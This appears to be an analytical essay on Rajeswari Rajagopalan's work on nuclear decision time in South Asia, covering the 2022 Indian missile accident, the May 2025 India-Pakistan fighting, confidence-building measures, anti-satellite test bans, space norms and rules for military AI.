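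India and Pakistan already have so little warning of a missile attack that hypersonic missiles could reduce it only slightly. Islamabad and Delhi are about 690 kilometres apart, and an ordinary ballistic missile covers that distance in a little over six minutes, and 300 kilometres in about four. If the other steps take the same four minutes, leaders would have about two minutes to decide in the first case and none in the second. Gliders could make more difference between India and China, whose main cities are much further apart, but Rajagopalan considers nuclear escalation less likely there.

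### The pull towards launch-on-warning

Rajagopalan comes closest to an argument about decision time in a chapter she wrote with Samyak Rai Leekha and Pulkit Mohan for *Future Warfare and Technology* (2022), which she edited. They argue that new technologies make surprise attacks more likely, because defenders may not detect or counter them in time. An attacker might then consider killing the other side's leaders or destroying its ability to retaliate. Rajagopalan and her co-authors think governments are unlikely to do this in normal circumstances, but fear of such an attack could push a state towards launch-on-warning, or lead one with a small arsenal to build more warheads.

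The chapter makes this argument about nuclear states in general and doesn't apply it to India, China or Pakistan. It also doesn't mention that launch-on-warning requires a reliable warning and enough time to act on it, and that a government with 45 seconds has neither. Such a government would have to let officers fire without consulting it, automate part of the response, or make its forces able to survive an attack. Missile submarines on constant patrol would let India wait, but Rajagopalan estimates that it is still years from having enough of them.

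China has been trying to get more warning of missile attacks. In *Russia-China strategic alliance gets a new boost with missile early warning system* (Observer Research Foundation, 2019), Rajagopalan discussed Putin's announcement that Russia was helping China build a system to detect intercontinental missile launches. Putin said only Russia and the United States then had such a system. The full system would combine ground radars with satellites. Russian media reported a contract of about $60 million for the software.

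She treated the project as evidence of a closer Russian-Chinese alliance. She doubted a Chinese analyst's suggestion that the two countries might run a joint system, because warning systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets and the two have fought each other before. The column does not discuss how the project could affect decision time. A longer warning would give Chinese leaders time to check whether an alarm is false, but also time to launch before the missiles land. Rajagopalan's worry about Chinese launch-on-warning stems from the second possibility.

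### AI and autonomous weapons

Rajagopalan has written little about AI, much of it with co-authors. The 2022 chapter lists surveillance, cyber security and logistics among the military uses of AI, but does not discuss how a commander should treat a machine's advice during a crisis. A program that sorts radar data faster could give officers more time to decide, but checking its answer would use up much of the time gained. If they did not check it, they might act on a mistake.

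Rajagopalan quotes an October 2022 speech in which Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". She treats the speech as one possible explanation for China's nuclear expansion, but does not claim that China has put AI in charge of any nuclear decision.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Rajagopalan, Leekha and Mohan summarise the legal dispute over such weapons. Critics doubt that the weapons can tell soldiers from civilians or judge how much civilian harm a target justifies. Supporters reply that the weapons would put fewer soldiers at risk, and that a machine without emotions might harm fewer civilians. The dispute concerns the conduct of war, and the chapter does not connect it to deterrence.

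In Rajagopalan and Patil's volume, Zachary Kallenborn writes about drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another, which both China and India are developing. Drones spread through the ocean could track submarines and so weaken the forces meant to survive a first strike. He also warns that errors could spread through a swarm. If one drone mistakes a school bus for a tank and attacks it, the others may follow. For India, the threat to submarines matters more to nuclear stability, because it could take away the forces that would allow its leaders to wait before deciding.

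Rajagopalan and her co-authors warn in the 2022 chapter that cyber weapons, AI and the spread of digital systems increase the dangers in nuclear command, and that an adversary might exploit them to cause unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Their concern is mostly hacking, and they take no position on whether AI should assess warnings or recommend a launch.

Manpreet Sethi addresses the risk of nuclear use more directly in the same 2022 volume. In Rajagopalan's summary, Sethi identifies two changes in nuclear doctrine and three in technology that are likely to affect future wars, but says nobody can be certain whether they will make nuclear use more likely.

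### The stray missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile flew more than 120 kilometres into Pakistan and landed at Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the incident about a day later, and India took another day to confirm publicly that it had launched the missile by accident during maintenance. In *The Many Unanswered Questions About India's Missile Accident* (The Diplomat, 2022), Rajagopalan wrote that both governments had acted maturely but that India had been lucky.

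Pakistan seems to have detected the missile in time. Scientific American reported that Pakistan's air force saw a fast object inside India turn towards Pakistan. But Rajagopalan asked whether Pakistan's air defences had gaps, because Indian officials disputed the launch site and flight path that Pakistan gave.

Identifying the missile was harder. Indian officials told reporters it was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* cites an unnamed Pakistani official who called it nuclear-capable, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* found no public evidence that a BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead. If officials still disagreed days later, a radar crew could hardly have settled the question while the missile was in the air.

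Rajagopalan thought the most dangerous uncertainty was when India had warned Pakistan. Pakistan's national security adviser said that India had not used the military hotline, while India said it had informed Pakistan well before the public announcement. She noted that both accounts could be true if India had used another channel, and worried about how much the two governments would trust each other in a future crisis.

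India might also have been able to stop the missile. In an interview with Karan Thapar for The Wire, reported by ttef.in, Rajagopalan said she could not believe that the missile had no self-destruct mechanism. She suggested that the crew might have been waiting for permission to use it, might not have known how, might have tried and failed, or might have noticed the problem only when the missile was out of range. She acknowledged that these were assumptions, because India had released so little information. If the crew was waiting for permission or noticed the problem too late, the Indian side would have run out of time to decide.

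The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* attributes the accident's calm outcome largely to circumstances. A new ceasefire was holding, Pakistan was preoccupied with its Afghan border, and India was preoccupied with its Chinese one. Pakistan's military also said the missile was certainly unarmed. Pakistani leaders had little to lose by waiting, since one missile could not have destroyed their nuclear forces. The accident is therefore weak evidence that either country would be as patient if several missiles were fired, or during a war.

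### May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir that April. India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan for the first time, including the BrahMos, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*. Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India, also for the first time. Both countries used drones against each other on a larger scale than ever before.

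The attacks spread quickly. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, reports that Pakistan sent drones against bases in 15 places on the night of 7 May. The next day, Indian drones struck Pakistani radars, and Pakistan attacked 36 places with drones and missiles. India then hit air defences at six sites, while Pakistan attacked 26 air bases.

The strikes on radars are most directly relevant to decision time. India had an ordinary military reason for them, since its aircraft and missiles are safer when Pakistan cannot detect them. But a country that loses radars also gets less warning of the next attack, and its officers cannot be sure that attack will be conventional. Pakistan's ballistic missiles created a similar problem for India, because Pakistan also has short-range nuclear missiles.

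Drones give the defender more time than missiles do. One flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to cover 100 kilometres. But it is hard to decide how serious the attack is, and faster sensors would not solve that. A drone may be gathering intelligence, testing air defences or carrying a bomb, and neither India nor Pakistan has much experience of what the other considers a grave step. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* concludes that drones have made it harder for both militaries to judge how far a conflict has escalated.

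Rajagopalan discussed the crisis in a video interview that November, *Rajeswari Rajagopalan* (Stimson Center, 2025). The interview covers the move towards limited conventional war between nuclear powers, information warfare, and the limits of Cold War nuclear theory. Less than four minutes of it is about China's role and emerging technologies. As in her work on the 2022 accident, she focuses more on how governments interpret and manage a crisis than on the speed of the weapons.

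The fighting probably also changed how Pakistan would interpret another stray missile. Before March 2022, India had never fired a cruise missile at Pakistan, which made an accident easier to believe. Pakistani officers now know that India has used the BrahMos against them, and if they detected another one, they would still have only a few minutes to decide what it meant.

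## Confidence-building measures and rules for space

A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as a hotline or notice of missile tests, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. Every 1 January, for example, India and Pakistan exchange lists of the nuclear sites they have promised not to attack. Arms control goes further and limits the weapons themselves. In the Bangkok Treaty of 1995, ten Southeast Asian states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. A norm is a shared expectation of conduct, written or unwritten. India and Pakistan have not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, although neither has signed the treaty that bans such tests.

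Rajagopalan mostly proposes norms and confidence-building measures. She considers treaties the ideal, but thinks the major powers trust each other too little to conclude new ones.

### What the three states have already agreed

| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 1988 | No attacks on each other's nuclear facilities, and a yearly exchange of lists | Radars, satellites and command networks |
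| India and Pakistan, 1991 | Combat aircraft stay at least 10 km from the border | Missiles |
| India and Pakistan, 2005 | Notice of ballistic missile tests | Cruise missiles, drones and anti-satellite interceptors |
| India and Pakistan, 2007 | Immediate notice of a nuclear weapons accident that could spread radiation or start a nuclear war | Accidents with conventional missiles |
| India and China, 1996 | No shooting within 2 km of the disputed border, and notice of large exercises nearby | Nuclear weapons, missile tests and satellites |

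The 2005 agreement comes closest to covering the weapons that worry Rajagopalan. Each country gives at least three days' notice before the launch window opens, and keeps its launch sites at least 40 kilometres and its impact areas at least 75 kilometres from the border. A radar crew that knows about a test is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But the agreement covers only surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, so it would not have applied to the cruise missile India fired by accident in 2022 or the interceptor it used against a satellite in 2019. A hypersonic glider is a borderline case, because a ballistic rocket launches it but it does not follow a ballistic path.

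India and Pakistan came close to losing these arrangements in 2025. That April, after the attack in Kashmir, India suspended the treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, and Pakistan claimed the right to suspend every bilateral agreement. Even so, the two armies' directors of military operations, who have had a hotline for decades, agreed to the 10 May ceasefire in a call. The two governments also exchanged their nuclear lists on 1 January 2026, as they had every year since 1992. These measures may have survived because they require so little. Neither country has to admit inspectors or give up a weapon, and neither can check that the other's list is complete.

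India and China have no nuclear agreement. Their 1996 accord also provided for limits on tanks, guns and missiles near the border, but they never settled the numbers. The accord's rule against shooting probably helps to explain why soldiers at Galwan in 2020 fought with clubs and stones, though some were still killed. Relations have since improved somewhat. The two governments agreed on border patrols in October 2024 and on additional talks between generals in August 2025.

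China has long declined to discuss nuclear weapons with India, since doing so might imply that it accepts India as a nuclear-weapon state. But China has exchanged warnings of missile launches with Russia under a 2009 agreement, so it doesn't object to the practice itself. A multilateral arrangement could avoid the question of India's status. In 2016 India joined one, the Hague Code of Conduct, whose members announce their ballistic missile and space launches in advance, but China and Pakistan have not joined.

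### Cooperation and communication

Rajagopalan's most regional proposal deals with access to satellites, not nuclear weapons. In *The Case for Outer Space Cooperation in South Asia* (The Diplomat, 2019), she argued that confidence-building measures could help the region's poorer countries gain this access. Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka and the Maldives need satellites for communications and for flood and storm warnings, but they worry that accepting help from India or China would draw them into the rivalry between the two.

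Asia has two regional space organisations, one led by Japan and the other by China, and Rajagopalan pointed out that they did not work together. She suggested that they jointly build and launch satellites for disaster warning. Pakistan and Bangladesh already belonged to both, so cooperation would not require any country to switch organisations. She also wanted India, China and Japan to combine their systems for tracking objects in orbit, particularly over the southern hemisphere, where coverage was weak.

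Shared tracking would do more for crisis stability than shared weather satellites. If Indian and Chinese officers had the same record of debris approaching an Indian satellite, they would be less likely to argue about whether China had attacked the satellite. But the data that help an operator avoid a collision also help a missile crew find a target, so both armed forces have a reason to withhold their best measurements. India tested its anti-satellite missile two months after the article appeared. Even civilian cooperation had already run into trouble, since Pakistan had declined to take part in the communications satellite that India launched for its neighbours in 2017.

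Rajagopalan discussed crisis communication in *The Chinese Spy Balloon Incident*, a February 2023 column. A Chinese balloon had drifted over Montana, near American missile fields, and the United States shot it down a week after detecting it. She called for standard operating procedures that the United States and China would agree on in advance, and for open channels to keep such incidents from getting out of hand. She wanted the procedures to begin "at the great power level".

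She acknowledged that her proposal assumed China had behaved badly because procedures were missing. Later in the column, she gave evidence against that assumption. China had let large pieces of its spacecraft fall to Earth uncontrolled. She attributed this to disregard for other people's safety, because China clearly had the skill to avoid it. If she is right about the cause, a new procedure would do little unless China also had something to lose by ignoring it.

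After the missile accident of 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not used the existing hotline. A rule that set a deadline for the call and extended the 2007 agreement to conventional missiles would have addressed that failure more directly than adding another channel.

### The test ban

The United States announced in April 2022 that it would stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and asked other countries to do the same. On 7 December the UN General Assembly backed this call by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, in its resolution *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022). Russia and China voted against it and India abstained, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022).

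Twelve days later Rajagopalan published a column in The Diplomat, *Why an ASAT Test Ban Is Important*, warning that nobody could take continued access to space for granted if current trends persisted. Her support for a ban is her clearest departure from Indian policy. It is consistent with her defence of the 2019 test, because India had already tested and a treaty could no longer shut it out beforehand.

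Some Indian analysts think India needs more anti-satellite tests. The Observer Research Foundation, where Rajagopalan then worked, also published the case against a test ban. *An A-SAT Test Ban Can Wait* presents the 2019 test as a response to China's growing lead in counterspace weapons and notes that the UN resolution is not binding. A ban would stop India's testing after one successful interception, which is a drawback for anyone who wants India to catch up.

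That drawback is smaller than it looks, because the resolution covers only destructive tests. According to a commentary from the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi (CAPS, 2023), Russia and China had carried out several tests in the previous decade without producing much debris, until Russia destroyed a satellite in November 2021. India could also test without producing much debris. But the ban would therefore do little to slow an arms race. It would protect satellites from debris in peacetime, while China and India could keep and improve their missiles.

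China's opposition is a bigger obstacle to the ban than India's abstention. South Asian Voices' *Strategic Ambiguity in Indian Outer Space Policy* describes a "security 'trilemma'" in which American space programmes drive Chinese ones, which drive India's. An Indian vote for the ban might embarrass China, but it would not remove China's main reason for keeping these weapons.

### From treaties to responsible behaviour

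From July 2018 to July 2019, Rajagopalan was technical adviser to a UN Group of Governmental Experts on preventing an arms race in space, according to her author page at The Diplomat. Experts from 25 countries considered what a legally binding agreement might contain, but they finished in Geneva in March 2019 without agreeing on a substantive report. India carried out its anti-satellite test during their final session.

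A larger UN working group, open to all member states, then tried to define responsible behaviour instead of drafting a treaty. It ended on 1 September 2023, also without consensus. In *Defining 'Responsible Behavior' in Space Is a Growing Necessity*, Rajagopalan put almost all the blame on Russia, though China, Iran and Venezuela had supported it. She proposed that states write down even the obvious rules, such as not creating long-lasting debris, not interfering with one another's satellites, and showing "due regard" for other countries' activities, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already requires.

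Her debris rule is looser than the test ban. India could argue that its test complied because most of the debris was short-lived, but China could not argue this about its 2007 test. The rule would therefore be easier for New Delhi to accept, which might lead Beijing to suspect that it was designed to suit India.

Russia objected that "responsible" is a political word. Its delegate had asked in 2022 who would judge states, and by what criteria. Rajagopalan replied that the talks were meant to settle this by turning the word into a list of principles. Her reply addresses the criteria but doesn't say who would judge. A written ban on interference is of limited use to India if China denies having interfered and no one has the authority to decide whether it did.

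She also argued that governments should build political confidence first and insist on legal measures later. Indian diplomats have usually emphasized legal measures more, describing voluntary measures as a supplement to a binding treaty, not a substitute. Her sequence is more realistic while the major powers are at odds. But voluntary measures also depend on trust, and a government can abandon them more easily than a treaty.

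Another UN expert group did agree on a report in August 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* describes a later session of UN talks as somewhat more constructive than earlier ones, but says governments still disagreed about which capabilities to regulate, how to verify the rules and where to start.

### Judging the consequences

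*A Consequence-based Approach Is Needed for Space Security* (The Diplomat, 2023) tried to avoid the dispute over which capabilities to regulate. Governments have never agreed on what a space weapon is, because so many ordinary satellites, including those that refuel others, could serve as one. Japan and the European Union therefore wanted rules about behaviour, which others can observe. Rajagopalan regards such rules as a first step, but thinks they help too little once a government complains of interference.

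She proposes instead that states first prohibit actions based on their likely consequences, whatever tool the attacker used. Jamming a satellite, hacking it and damaging it with a laser would all count as interference if they disrupted its operation. A state that believed it had been attacked would then present evidence of the effect, such as lost data or lost contact with the satellite, and the seriousness of that effect would guide the response.

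| Approach | What it restricts | Evidence of a breach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By capability | Certain weapons | An inventory or inspection | Many satellites have both peaceful and hostile uses |
| By behaviour | Certain acts, such as interfering with a satellite | Observation of the act | Jamming and hacking are hard to observe |
| By consequence | Acts that disrupt satellites, whatever the tool | Lost data or lost contact | The loss does not identify the culprit |

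If a Chinese jammer near the border blocked an Indian radar satellite for ten minutes, China could argue under a capability rule that a jammer on a truck is not a space weapon. Under Rajagopalan's approach, India would only have to show what it lost. The approach also discourages overreaction, since losing ten minutes of images would hardly justify destroying a satellite. This partly answers Tellis's objection about proportion.

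However, the same ten minutes of jamming matter much more if Chinese troops are moving at the time. The Chinese officer who orders the jamming may not know what India will fail to see, and so cannot predict how serious India will consider the offence. A rule that depends on consequences can only deter an attacker who can foresee them. Rajagopalan does not specify a threshold at which a disruption becomes serious, or a body to decide disputed cases.

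Identifying who caused a loss is a greater problem, because a malfunction can have the same effect as an attack. Under her approach, India can establish that it has suffered a loss, but it would still need technical evidence that China caused it. Producing that evidence might reveal what a secret satellite can do and where it is weak.

Rajagopalan's approach also applies late. If a Chinese satellite parks a few hundred metres from an Indian one, it has not yet done any damage, but India has good reason to worry. A behavioural rule, such as a minimum distance or a duty to give notice before approaching, would apply before any damage occurred. She intended her approach to build on such rules, and India would need both in this case.

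In *Geopolitical Risks and Implications for International Peace and Security*, her notes for a UN seminar, Rajagopalan (2021) argued for rules even though she thinks deterrence has helped to keep the peace in space. In her view, fear of retaliation has kept states from using missiles against satellites, but it may not restrain them from less damaging attacks. Deterrence also encourages secrecy, which makes rivals more insecure and leads them to arm further. Debris from a fight between two countries could also damage satellites belonging to many others. She also raised the possibility that a private company whose satellite was hit might retaliate on its own, for example with a cyberattack on a power grid.

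### Russia's suspected nuclear weapon

In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a new space weapon, reportedly a nuclear device that would disable satellites. In *Why Russia's Latest Space Weapon Is So Dangerous*, Rajagopalan feared that deploying a nuclear explosive in orbit, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty, would effectively kill the treaty. She compared the treaty with the norm against anti-satellite tests, which had held from the mid-1980s until China broke it in 2007, and argued that restoring a norm is much harder than breaking one.

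In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Rajagopalan reported in The Diplomat's *Why the Japan-US WMD in Space Resolution Was Critical* (2024) that thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. She thought the resolution mattered because the draft also urged states not to develop such weapons for use in orbit, which the treaty does not forbid.

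Russia and China had proposed an amendment to cover all types of weapons and call for a binding agreement, but it did not win enough votes. Covering all weapons would have brought back the unresolved question of what a space weapon is. A ban limited to nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction is easier to define but hardly easier to verify, since engineers can design a warhead for orbit in an ordinary weapons laboratory.

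The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, adopted a similar text in December 2024 with 167 votes in favour, according to *The Adoption of the Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space Resolution* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024). The vote showed that the norm still has wide support, but the resolution does not bind Russia. Rajagopalan's column does not discuss India, which has an interest in the matter because a nuclear explosion in low orbit would endanger the Indian satellites that watch the Chinese border as well as American ones.

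### Rules for AI

Rajagopalan's proposals on communication, testing and interference include nothing specific to AI. Other analysts have addressed the region's AI risks directly, including Sahar Khan in March 2026 and the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), which surveyed Indians and Pakistanis for an April 2025 study.

Her consequence-based approach could cover some military uses of AI without changes, because it applies regardless of the tool used. If a drone crosses the Line of Control and destroys a radar, Pakistan suffers the same loss whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The approach is unsuited to nuclear command, where governments need a rule about conduct because they cannot wait to see what a faulty warning system causes. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. India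 and Pakistan have no equivalent joint statement.

India and Pakistan also disagree on autonomous weapons. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, in 2013, while India was one of only four states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in December 2023. Limits on these weapons would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, because an inspector cannot easily tell how much a drone's software decides, and an operator can change the software after the inspection. A duty to report accidents would be easier to agree on. For example, if a software error sent an Indian drone into Pakistan, India could report the error without disclosing the code.
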